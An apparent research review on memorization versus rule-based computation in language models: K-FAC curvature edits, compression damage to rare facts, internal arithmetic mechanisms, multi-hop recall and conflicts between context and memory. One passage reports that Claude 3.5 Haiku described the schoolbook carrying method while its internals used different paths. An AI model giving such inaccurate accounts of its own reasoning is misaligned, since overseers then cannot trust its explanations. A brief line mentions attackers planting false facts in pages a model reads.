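Earlier studies found that the loss on a single memorized example is sharply curved. A model that reproduces a passage exactly may depend on a few precisely tuned weights, so a slight change to them ruins the passage. But each memorized example depends on different directions in weight space, and a direction that is sharp for one example is flat for nearly all the others. Merullo and colleagues argue that these directions are therefore flat when the loss is averaged over a whole dataset.

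Suppose a model has 1,000 training examples and has memorized one of them. One direction in its weights serves all the examples, and another serves only the memorized one:

| Curvature | Shared direction | Memorizing direction |
|---|---|---|
| For the memorized example | 2 | 500 |
| For each of the other 999 | 2 | 0 |
| Average over all 1,000 | 2 | 0.5 |

The memorizing direction is 250 times as sharp as the shared one for the memorized example, but only a quarter as sharp when averaged over all examples. Moving the weights by 0.1 along the memorizing direction adds 2.5 to the loss on the memorized example and only 0.0025 to the average loss. The increase of 2.5 cuts the probability of the right answer to about a twelfth of what it was. The same move along the shared direction adds 0.01 to every example's loss.

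The average also depends on repetition. If four of the 1,000 examples were copies of the memorized one, both directions would have an average curvature of 2. A very common fact could therefore have its own entry and still produce high average curvature. Low average curvature is evidence that few inputs in the sample use a direction, but it doesn't show whether the direction belongs to a lookup mechanism or to a rule the model rarely uses.

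### The K-FAC edit

The Fisher information matrix, F, measures how strongly a model's predictions react to small changes in its weights, and it serves as an estimate of the average curvature. It has a row and a column for every weight. For a weight matrix with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, F would have 16 trillion entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), a method that Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training, replaces it with two much smaller matrices:

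A = E[a aᵀ], G = E[g gᵀ], F ≈ G ⊗ A

Here a is the vector entering the weight matrix, g is the gradient at its output (how much the loss would change with each output number), and E is an average over positions in the text. A and G are the covariances of a and g, computed without subtracting the mean. The Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies each entry of G by the whole matrix A. In the example, A and G together have only 17 million entries.

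For unit vectors u and v, the component u vᵀ of the weight matrix detects the input pattern v and writes the output pattern u. Its curvature is E[(u·g)² (v·a)²], which K-FAC approximates as E[(u·g)²] · E[(v·a)²] by treating the two factors as independent. This product is the component's score, and it equals λμ if u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ and v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ. A component scores high if its input pattern is strong in the sample and the loss is sensitive to its output pattern.

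Merullo and colleagues collected A and G from about 20 million tokens of OLMo training text. They then wrote each weight matrix W as a sum of components, with coefficients

C(i, j) = uᵢᵀ W vⱼ

They ranked the components by λᵢμⱼ, kept the highest until their products made up 60% of the total, and set the coefficients of the rest to zero. For example, if G has eigenvalues 3 and 1 and A has eigenvalues 4 and 1, the products are 12, 4, 3 and 1. The largest is 60% of the total, so the edit would remove the other three components.

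The edit changed two of the three weight matrices in the MLP blocks of layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 32-layer model. It left attention and all the other layers unchanged. The researchers picked the layers and the 60% threshold by testing different settings on sequences they knew the model had memorized, so the method still needs some labelled examples.

They also found that the unedited model responded differently to memorized text and other text. At the input to the MLP block in layer 22, the half of the input patterns with the lowest curvature responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text. The tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to other text.

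### From recitation to reasoning

Merullo and colleagues measured recitation by prompting OLMo-2 7B with 64 tokens from memorized passages of its training text. The model produced the next 48 tokens exactly in 99.9% of cases before the edit and in 3.4% afterwards. For famous quotations, where it only had to supply the last eight tokens, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, dividing the probability of the average token by about 1.2. Some of the memorized text was still recoverable. When the researchers shifted the prompt's position in the passage, the average stretch that the edited model recited correctly doubled from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

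Other abilities suffered to very different degrees. The edited model kept 95–106% of its original performance on logical reasoning, 93–99% on open-book questions (which come with a text containing the answer), 74–86% on closed-book factual questions, and 66–74% on mathematics. The table compares some of the individual scores with those after BalancedSubnet (BSN), a rival edit that learns which parameters to switch off from a list of passages to forget:

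| Test | Unedited | K-FAC edit | BSN edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Trivia with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| The same kind of trivia without a source | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% | 45.6% |

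The damage can be limited to a single calculation, as one of the mathematics problems shows. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model's solution matched the original model's wording exactly and correctly gave 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, but it added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Some of its other solutions differed more from the original model's. Still, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary from Goodfire, the company where the researchers work, attributes the lower mathematics scores largely to such arithmetic errors.

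The pattern holds even when the test format stays the same. The edited model had to write out its answers to trivia questions both with and without a source text, but it kept 95% of its score with the source and 83% without. In MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8% on mathematics but stayed at about 26% on computer science. However, reasoning and calculation are less clearly separated than the ranges suggest. The edited model kept only 88% of its score on a task of judging whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, which involves both reasoning and adding up distances.

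Length explains part of the gap between recitation and factual recall. If each token independently had a 93% chance of surviving the edit, a 48-token passage would survive about 3% of the time and a two-token answer 86% of the time, both close to the measured rates. But 56% of the eight-token quotations would also have survived, and only 16% did, so the edit harmed memorized wording more than length alone would explain.

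### Company heads and largest cities

Merullo and colleagues also broke the results down for 26 factual relations. Average accuracy fell from 74.9% to 64.4%, but accuracy on the most frequent relations, such as a country's largest city and a band's lead singer, changed by a few percentage points or not at all. Accuracy on the rarest relation, between companies and their chief executives, dropped by 78% relative to the unedited model.

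The researchers didn't count these facts in OLMo-2's training text. They ordered the relations by how linear each was in an earlier OLMo model, which had different training text, and assumed the two would be similar. Linearity followed co-occurrence closely in that earlier model, so the order is probably about right. But strictly, they found only that relations with poor linear maps in one model are fragile in another. The relations also differ in more than frequency. For example, most chief executives' names are several tokens long, and the model has to get every token right.

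Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, avoid some of these problems by comparing facts within one relation. They damaged eight models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and recorded how often each still gave the capitals it had answered correctly before the damage. They also counted how often each country and its capital appear together in Dolma, a substitute for the models' own training text. Pairs with higher counts survived better in all eight models, with a median rank correlation of 0.42. When the answer was a code that the model could copy from the prompt, its frequency hardly mattered (a correlation of 0.08).

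How well a capital survives damage to the model seems to depend on the capital's own frequency. Capitals that were more common in Dolma survived better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.70 after controlling for the country's frequency. The country's frequency made little difference once the capital's was held constant (between −0.22 and 0.18). When a damaged model gave the wrong capital, that capital was usually more common than the right one.

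### Other kinds of damage

Wang and Bagci didn't use the K-FAC edit. Four of their seven kinds of damage were random. They added noise to the weights, set random weights to zero, switched off random neurons in the MLP blocks, or removed random layers. The other three were compression methods, which shrink a model to make it cheaper to run. Two of these, Wanda and SparseGPT, are pruning methods that delete weights, and GPTQ is a quantization method that stores weights with fewer digits. They described the results with

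share of ability kept = exp(−n · h)

where h is the strength of the damage and n the fragility of the task. At h = 1, a task with n = 0.5 keeps 61% of its original performance and a task with n = 2 keeps 14%.

Within a model, tasks failed in nearly the same order under different random damage, with a median correlation of 0.90. Compression produced an order close to that of random damage (0.875). Rare facts were lost first under all seven kinds of damage, and sums became more fragile with each extra number to add. If nearly any damage has these effects, the fragility of rare facts and arithmetic under the K-FAC edit may not be evidence of anything special about low-curvature directions, since these abilities might simply be easier to disrupt.

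Tasks were more fragile when the unedited model gave the right answer only a small lead over the best alternative, and the size of this lead explained about 63% of the variation in fragility between tasks. But the lead doesn't explain the effect of frequency on individual facts, since rarer answers were still lost sooner when Wang and Bagci compared facts with similar leads.

If rare facts have their own sharp directions, they should also be fragile under random damage. Random noise moves the weights a little in every direction, so the expected rise in an example's loss depends on the sum of its curvatures. In the two-direction case, this sum is 502 for the memorized example and 2 for the others. The memorized example's loss would therefore rise most under noise, and also under an edit that removes directions with low average curvature. To show that rare facts depend especially on those directions,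 an experiment would have to compare the K-FAC edit with random damage that harms ordinary text equally.

BSN is only a partial substitute for this comparison. It raised the loss on ordinary text slightly more than the K-FAC edit did, but the model kept 98% of its score on trivia answered without a source and 90% on GSM8K. An edit can therefore heavily damage recitation without destroying the model's ability to recall facts or do arithmetic. But BSN changes few parameters, which are chosen to spare ordinary text. It also often made the model write "measure measure measure" when the prompt came from a memorized passage, so it may have interrupted recitation without erasing what the model had stored.

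The shared order didn't hold for tasks with long answers, such as step-by-step reasoning, so it can't explain why the K-FAC edit harmed written-out mathematics but spared logic. The order also differed between models under GPTQ.

Heavy quantization can have a similar effect on words. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that heavily quantizing LFM2.5-1.2B, a small model, reduced its ability to define rare words by 49%, while the 7.6% drop for common words wasn't statistically significant. The larger Gemma-2-9B showed no drop for either, so the effect depends on how much quantization degrades a given model.

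Other work suggests the opposite. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) compressed three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters using 11 methods and tested them on PopQA. The compressed models were still most accurate on popular subjects, but in nearly every case they kept a larger share of their original accuracy on obscure ones. For example, after mild layer removal, 19.1% of correct answers about obscure subjects became wrong, compared with 38–40% of those about better-known subjects.

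Wang and Bagci suggest that the conflict arises because Wu and colleagues sorted questions by the popularity of the subject rather than the frequency of the answer. Their other objection, that the comparison included facts the intact models didn't know, can't fully explain the conflict, because the 19.1% covers only answers that were originally correct. A better explanation may be that models get many answers about obscure subjects right by using heuristics, such as guessing a country from a name, and these heuristics may survive compression. The pattern was less consistent on Head-to-Tail, another set of questions sorted by popularity.

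An older result is harder to reconcile with the idea that minor parts of the weights hold rare facts. *The Truth is in There* (2023) reports that removing the smallest components of a weight matrix sometimes corrected a model's answers, mostly for facts that were rare in the Pile. In some cases the removed components had favoured a wrong answer of the right type. The method ranks components by size rather than curvature, and the finding concerns only answers that improved. But it shows that a model can store a rare fact in the major components while the minor ones interfere with recalling it.

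### What low curvature can mean

The closest replication of the K-FAC result comes from small networks. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on ordinary pictures and 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could learn only by memorizing them. They calculated each layer's Fisher matrix exactly instead of using K-FAC. When they kept only the sharpest 45 or so directions in the first layer, accuracy on ordinary pictures was close to its maximum, but the network recognized fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, no cut-off separated the ordinary pictures from the noise images.

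The separation also depended on the data used to calculate curvature. In a network trained on 10% wrong labels, the sharpest directions favoured the true labels when the researchers used only correctly labelled pictures. When they included the wrong labels, the separation for the network as a whole broke down. Curvature thus depends partly on the sample researchers choose, and 20 million tokens is a small sample for measuring rare facts. One version of Dolma has 2.6 trillion tokens. A pair that appears together 1,000 times in it would average 0.008 joint appearances in a representative sample of 20 million tokens, and a pair that appears together 100,000 times would average less than one.

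The sample never states most facts, so any direction that only one such fact uses will look flat, whether the fact is rare or fairly common. Frequent facts probably survive the edit for some other reason. They might share components with other text about the same people and places, or the model might store them in several layers, only three of which the edit changed. Recalculating A and G from text about companies and their chief executives would help show why that relation had low curvature. If the relation then survived the edit, its low curvature would have come from how rarely the sample mentions such facts, not from a different kind of mechanism.

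Bernstein and colleagues also show how useful information can disappear along with noise. In a simplified linear model with r useful features, d features of pure noise and n training examples, each noise feature has a variance of 1. A useful feature stands out from the noise only if its variance exceeds

1 + √(d / (n − r))

With 100 noise features and n − r = 400, the threshold is 1.5. An edit that removes low-curvature directions would also discard much of the information in a useful feature below this threshold. Rare but useful facts could be lost this way if their signal in the data is too weak to stand out.

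Low-curvature directions can hold facts. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) used K-FAC to write new facts into Llama 3 8B, changing the weights only in directions that were flat for a sample of abilities they wanted to preserve. Other abilities, including school mathematics, fell by less than 1% on average. This doesn't show that ordinary training puts rare facts in flat directions. OLMo-2's mathematics may have been damaged more because its weights were changed more. Curvature predicts the effect of small changes, and setting whole components to zero can be a large change.

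Merullo and colleagues allow that the edit may damage more than memorized material. They suggest that a model with 7 billion parameters may have memorized arithmetic problems, or that calculation may need precise directions that other text seldom uses. Those directions could even form a sophisticated procedure. They found that simple sums activated the low-curvature components more strongly than ordinary text did, which supports the idea that these components have a narrow use. But either a stored table of sums or an algorithm could produce that activation, and removing either would leave a model that sets out the sheep problem correctly and then gets the total wrong.

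## Arithmetic and multi-step questions: tables, heuristics and rules

A model could work out 23 × 18 without ever having read the answer, which isn't true of a country's capital. Arithmetic is therefore a good way to test whether a model uses a stored table or an algorithm. Accuracy alone won't show which it uses, because a model that does better on problems with common numbers isn't necessarily looking up the answers.

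### Common and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted the whole numbers in the Pile and tested three models trained on it, the largest of which was GPT-J. Each prompt contained up to 16 solved examples and a question such as "What is 23 times 18?" The first number was below 100 and the second was at most 50. For each first number, they averaged the model's accuracy over many second numbers and then calculated

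performance gap = accuracy for the most frequent tenth − accuracy for the least frequent tenth

They also sorted the questions by co-occurrence frequency, counting how often the two numbers, or the first number and the answer, appeared within five words of each other. GPT-J's results were:

| Task (solved examples) | Accuracy | Gap by first number | Gap by both numbers | Gap by first number and answer |
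|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication (2) | 35.9% | 77.6 points | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Multiplication (16) | 40.9% | 73.3 | 77.7 | 82.6 |
| Addition (2) | 88.2% | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Addition (16) | 88.6% | 16.4 | 27.3 | 31.0 |

Unit conversions varied just as much. With 16 examples, the gap was 82.7 points for converting minutes to seconds and zero for converting decades to years, which GPT-J always got right. That conversion only requires adding a 0 to the end of the number.

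Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to reason wouldn't do much worse on rarer terms. But they make no causal claim and warn of possible confounds. An obvious one is that common numbers are often easier to calculate with. Texts mention 10 more often than 37, for example, and multiplying by 10 is easier. Small numbers also tend to be more common than large ones.

These tests are too easy for newer models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave three models all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. GPT-J got 80.5% right and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%. Even if all of Llama's errors involved the rarest tenth of first numbers, its performance gap would be only 20 points. Leading models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and they can write out intermediate steps that turn a hard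 product into several easy ones. The gaps from 2022 were measured in models working at the limit of their ability. In a current model, a frequency effect would have to show up in longer calculations done without written steps, or in how confident the model is when it is right.

### Why a frequency effect does not imply lookup

A model can add common numbers more accurately than rare ones even if it has no table of stored sums. Suppose it turns each number into an internal vector and applies the same addition procedure to any two vectors. It has to learn each number's vector from text, and a number that appears less often may end up with a less accurate vector. The procedure then starts from a slightly wrong input and sometimes gives a wrong answer.

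A toy calculation shows how large the effect can be. Let the model read each number with a random error, add the two readings and round the result. The errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 for common numbers and 0.6 for rare ones, and the answer is right if the total error is below 0.5:

| Numbers in the sum | Standard deviation of the total error | Correct answers |
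|---|---|---|
| Both common | √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28 | 92% |
| One common, one rare | √(0.2² + 0.6²) = 0.63 | 57% |
| Both rare | √(0.6² + 0.6²) = 0.85 | 44% |

Multiplication magnifies such errors. If the model reads 23 as 23.1, then 23 + 18 comes to 41.1, which still rounds to the right answer. But 23 × 18 comes to 415.8, which rounds to 416 instead of 414. The gap can therefore be much larger for multiplication than for addition, as it was in GPT-J, even if the model doesn't look up answers.

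The weak point of this explanation is that even the rare numbers in Razeghi and colleagues' tests appear in the Pile on the order of millions of times, which might seem more than enough to learn an accurate vector. But many of these appearances are dates, prices and page numbers, from which a model may learn little about how the number behaves in a sum.

The two explanations make different predictions:

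| Test | Stored sums | One procedure, poorly learned numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Which count predicts accuracy | How often the two numbers appear with their sum | How often each number appears at all |
| Add two common numbers that never appear together | Fails | Succeeds |
| Add a rare number in a sum that texts often repeat | Succeeds | Often fails |
| Look at the wrong answers | Often answers to other, common sums | Close to the right answer, or wrong in one digit |
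| Use the same numbers in subtraction | Different numbers cause trouble | The same numbers cause trouble |
| Replace a rare number's vector with a more accurate one | No improvement | Improvement |

The 2022 results don't settle the first of these tests. With two examples, the multiplication gap was nearly as large for single numbers as for pairs, which fits a general procedure. But the gap grew when the count included the answer, as it would if the model had stored answers. The counts also rise and fall together, and a model might get common answers right more often because it tends to produce common numbers. To separate these effects, researchers would have to vary one count while holding the others constant.

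GPT-3 got 76.9% of two-digit additions right without any examples in the prompt. Its developers argued against memorization because exact phrases such as "23 + 18 =" were rare in its training text. This is some evidence for a general procedure, but texts can also connect numbers with their sum in other ways, for example in a table of accounts.

### Neurons that narrow down the answer

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) used activation patching on GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models as they answered prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP blocks from layer 16 onwards produce the answer. This circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance. About 200 neurons in each of these MLP blocks, or 1.5% of the block's neurons, were enough to answer correctly.

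A neuron is one of the values that an MLP block computes between its two weight matrices. Many of the important neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers, and some raise the logits of answers that fit the pattern. For example, one neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range.

Several neurons can together pick out an answer that none of them identifies alone. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron might support numbers from 150 to 180, another numbers ending in 8, and a third numbers from 120 to 160. Only 158 gets support from all three.

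Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to a recognizable pattern. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell less. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm or a memory of whole problems.

Each of these neurons uses a heuristic, because its cue is consistent with many answers. Together they come closer to a rule, because the same neurons are used in many different problems and respond to the numbers that determine the answer. But unlike school arithmetic, this method doesn't guarantee that the right answer will get the most support.

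Llama 3 8B seems to fail in this way. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than those it got right, but these neurons added slightly less to the logit of the correct answer. If neurons respond more weakly to rare numbers, a frequency effect could arise in the same way, even if no part of the mechanism is missing.

There is also no sign that a model starts with a table and replaces it later. In Pythia-6.9B, such neurons already produced most of the correct answers after 23,000 of 143,000 training steps, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic. At every checkpoint tested, switching off 25 neurons per layer that matched a problem reduced accuracy to nearly zero. It is not known what happened before the first of these checkpoints.

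### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with the vectors that represent numbers. They found that a formula with nine terms describes much of the vector for a number a between 0 and 99:

vector(a) ≈ C · [a, and cos(2πa / T) and sin(2πa / T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

C is a matrix fitted to the model's vectors. The first term places the numbers along a line. Each cosine and sine pair places them on a circle, with one full turn every T numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix.

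They argue that models add numbers by adding their angles on these circles, much as one adds hours by turning the hand of a clock. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Circle | 36 | 59 | Total, less full turns | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| T = 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| T = 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
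| T = 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The sum is 95 |

The last circle would be enough if the angles were exact. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so an error of up to 15° could give any number from 91 to 99. On the circle with T = 10 they are 36° apart, so the same error still gives a last digit of 5, which leaves 95 as the only number that fits both circles.

This redundancy seems to matter in practice. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line almost perfectly to GPT-J's number vectors (R² = 0.997). Yet adding numbers by their positions on this line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J got over 80% right. Small inaccuracies in the vectors can therefore make a calculation that relies on a single line give the wrong answer, as in the toy example, and combining several circles gives some protection.

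To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it a prompt with a different first number and then patched in a vector for the original number. The vector calculated from the helix formula raised the logit of the original answer by up to 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the model's own vector and 6.1 for a general-purpose nine-dimensional compression. A formula fitted on 80% of the numbers also worked for the other 20%, so the model represents different numbers in a common format.

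Other parts of the account are less certain. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that turns two angles into their sum. The helix for the answer also fitted Llama 3.1 8B less well than the other two models. For some tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the formula did worse than the general-purpose compression.

When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was exactly 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and exactly 10 too high in 27.9%. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits required carrying, which suggests that a failure to carry doesn't explain them. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace the errors of 10 to the final step, where the logits rise and fall with a period of 10. When the correct answer is 95, for example, 85 and 105 also get high logits.

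A table lookup could also produce such errors, even though they look like mistakes in a calculation. The vectors for 26 and 36 are similar because the two numbers share a last digit, so a model that searched a table for the most similar entry might find 26 + 59 instead of 36 + 59 and answer 85.

The helix and the bag of heuristics may partly describe the same neurons. For example, a neuron that is active for sums ending in 5 follows a wave with a period of 10. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with combinations of such waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. Nikankin and colleagues regard the waves as only part of the mechanism, because many neurons respond to other patterns.

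### How one model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined this sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. They trained a substitute for its MLP blocks that consists of features, units of which only a few are active at a time and many have a recognizable meaning. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features influence one another and the output for one prompt. For 36 + 59, the graph contains two main paths:

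- **Last digit:** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits. This activates a feature for sums ending in 5.
- **Approximate size:** Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. Features for sums ending in 95 receive input from both paths, and Claude answers correctly. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, so a model's own explanation isn't reliable evidence of how it reached an answer.

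The researchers checked the graph by changing features in the model. Suppressing the feature for a first number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, which has the same tens digit as before but the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the feature for a second number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 one might expect from 6 + 6. The paths are clearly separable, but the exact wrong answers are hard to predict.

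The features for pairs of digits form a table like the one children learn, and there is a mathematical reason why the model needs something like it. A feature becomes active when the contributions from its inputs add up to more than a threshold. Suppose a single feature had to detect, directly from the two digits, whether they add up to 5. Let u(x) be the contribution of the first digit and v(y) that of the second, with the threshold already subtracted. Then

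[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are positive. At least one on the right must then be positive, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3, which is 4, or 2 + 4, which is 6. The feature therefore can't detect a sum of 5 in one step. Features for particular pairs of digits provide the intermediate step.

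Each entry in this table covers many inputs. The entry for last digits 6 and 9, for example, covers 200 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The feature for this entry was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period began at minute 6 and was likely to last about 39 minutes. It was active again in a citation of volume 36 of a journal, where the model had to predict the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998.

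A rare sum can therefore benefit from what the model has learned from common ones, even though one of the steps is a lookup. The K-FAC edit might have removed narrow entries like this when it made the model get the total wrong in the sheep problem, but nobody has traced that error to particular entries.

None of these three studies of internal mechanisms relates its findings to how often the numbers appear in training text, and outside researchers can't count how often they appear in Claude's. Razeghi and colleagues counted the numbers but didn't look inside the models. Researchers could do both with GPT-J, since its training text is public and two of the internal studies cover it. They could check whether the helix fits rare numbers less well, and whether replacing the vectors for those numbers with vectors computed from the formula corrects the model's answers.

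### Arithmetic without zero

Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, tested what happens when a number never appears in the training problems. They trained models on 10,000 additions and subtractions with two to four single-digit numbers, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. They left out every problem with zero as an operand or as the answer. Zero therefore never appeared as a number, but the digit 0 still appeared at the end of answers such as 10 and made up 2.5% of the tokens the models learned to predict.

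The main model was the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. The researchers trained one version first on English web text, after removing mathematical symbols and nearly all numerals, and started another from scratch. Both learned to solve problems without zero but could not solve problems with it. Two open models of about a billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and Pythia, also failed when they had to learn arithmetic with new symbols.

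But when only 64 of the 10,000 training problems contained zero, the version that had learned English solved over 60% of new problems with zero, and with 1,024 it solved over 90%. The version without English needed about twice as many examples with zero to reach the same accuracy.

The model must have combined what it learned about zero from these 64 examples with what it already knew about the other numbers and the operators. The examples can't have worked as a table of whole problems, because 28,634 different problems with two to four numbers include a zero, and the model had seen at most about 0.2% of them.

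Zeng and colleagues then left out each of the other digits in turn. The model did best when the missing digit was in the middle of the range and worst when it was 0 or 9. In base-8 arithmetic, where the largest digit is 7, it did worst when the missing digit was 0 or 7. The researchers suggest that models can interpolate between numbers but can't extrapolate beyond them. In support of this, the vector for a missing 4 or 5 was similar to the vectors for more of the other digits than the vector for a missing 0 or 9 was.

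This result fits the idea of a shared procedure with poorly learned inputs. A table of sums would have no entries for either a missing 5 or a missing 0, so it can't explain why the model handles a missing 5 but not a missing 0. Seeing the numbers in answers may have been enough for the model to place 5 among its neighbours, but not to place 0 beyond the end of the range. However, the result may not carry over to rare numbers in ordinary text, because these are small models trained on a narrow task, and zero has a special role in arithmetic as well as an unusual position.

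### Two-step questions without shortcuts

Questions that combine two facts raise a similar problem. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model can identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother's name. If texts often mention the song and the mother together, it could also link them directly. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) found internal evidence that models used the two-step route, in over 80% of prompts for some types of question. On average, the evidence was substantial for the first step but only moderate for the second. Larger models did better on the first step but not on the second.

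This work didn't fully exclude shortcuts. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year of Scarlett Johansson's birth might answer "United States" because texts often mention her together with that country. In a follow-up, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) kept only questions whose starting point and answer don't appear together in any of 4.8 billion documents from public training corpora. They also removed questions whose answer a model could guess from part of a name. They estimated that 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset were open to shortcuts.

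They tested 41 models on the remaining 7,232 questions. For each model, they considered only questions for which it could give both facts separately. The model then had to answer without first writing down the intermediate fact. The best models got about 80% right when that fact was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located. When it was a year, they got only about 5% right. Models did much better when they wrote out the steps, and their results differed less between types of question.

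If a question's starting point and its answer never appear together in the training text, a model is unlikely to have stored the answer directly, just as it is unlikely to have stored the sum of two numbers that never appear together. The successes with countries are therefore good evidence that models can combine facts internally. Most of the models' training text is secret, but the results remained strong when the researchers also searched Google for joint appearances.

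However, the 80% figure comes from a narrow set of questions. Only 166 of the 7,232 questions involve a country as the intermediate fact, while 6,975 involve a year. Of the 166 country questions, 131 ask for the national anthem or numeric code of a university's country, and the other 35 ask about birthplaces or the founding year of a country.

The contrast between countries and years might reflect how often each separate fact appears in the training text, which probably mentions a university with its country more often than with its founding year. The country may therefore be more prominent in the university's vector by the time the second step uses it. Alternatively, a step may be harder when it has many possible results. Yang and colleagues cite a proof of a similar claim, but it applies only to single-layer transformers.

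A model can also use both routes at once. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the two-step path affects the answer even though a direct association also supports it. Both routes may support a correct answer to a frequent question, in which case removing one might not change it.

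### Which documents influence an answer

Another way to distinguish retrieval from calculation is to identify the training documents an answer depends on. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) attributes models' reasoning to procedural knowledge in their training text, meaning knowledge of how to do something rather than knowledge of particular answers.

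If so, the relevant frequency for a calculation may be how often the training text demonstrates the method, rather than how often it contains the particular numbers. But knowing which documents matter wouldn't show what the model learned from them. Many worked examples of addition could produce a helix, a set of heuristic neurons or a table of digit pairs, and the model could use any of these for many different sums.

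## Stored answers against answers given in the prompt

A model can also take an answer from the prompt, without recalling or calculating it. If the prompt begins "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital, the answer in the prompt conflicts with the one the model learned in training, Warsaw. Researchers use such conflicts to measure how strong a stored answer is. They also occur in practice, when a user corrects an outdated fact or an attacker plants a false one in a page the model reads.

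If a prompt says that the capital of Poland is London, a model can answer London just by copying. Some attention heads find an earlier point in the prompt where the current words appeared and raise the logit of whatever came next. Copying is rule-like because it works for any content, even an invented country with an invented capital. Recalling Warsaw is a lookup and works only if the model has stored that fact.

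Copying a word from the prompt isn't reasoning, because it doesn't involve checking that the word answers the question. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) negated the false claim, as in "The capital of Poland is not London". Pythia-160M still preferred the city in the prompt to the real capital in 97% of cases, compared with 96% without the "not". In Pythia-12B, adding "not" cut the share from 51% to 9%. The larger model's answers depended partly on what the sentence meant, while the smaller model apparently just copied the city.

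### The capitals experiment

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired 248 countries with other countries' capitals to make 62,992 prompts like the one about Poland. They ran them on GPT-2 models and on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and checked whether each reply contained the real capital (the memorized answer) or the city from the prompt (the in-context answer). They also counted how often each country and city appears in the Pile, Pythia's training text, and sorted the prompts into ten equal bins by each count.

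The more often a country appeared in the Pile, the more often the models gave its real capital. The models were also more likely to repeat a city from the prompt if it was rare, so they repeated Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, more often than Beijing. A pure copying mechanism would treat the two cities alike, so something the models learned about Beijing must interfere with copying, perhaps its strong association with China.

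Larger models gave memorized answers more often. The change appeared first for the most frequent countries and reached rarer ones as the models grew.

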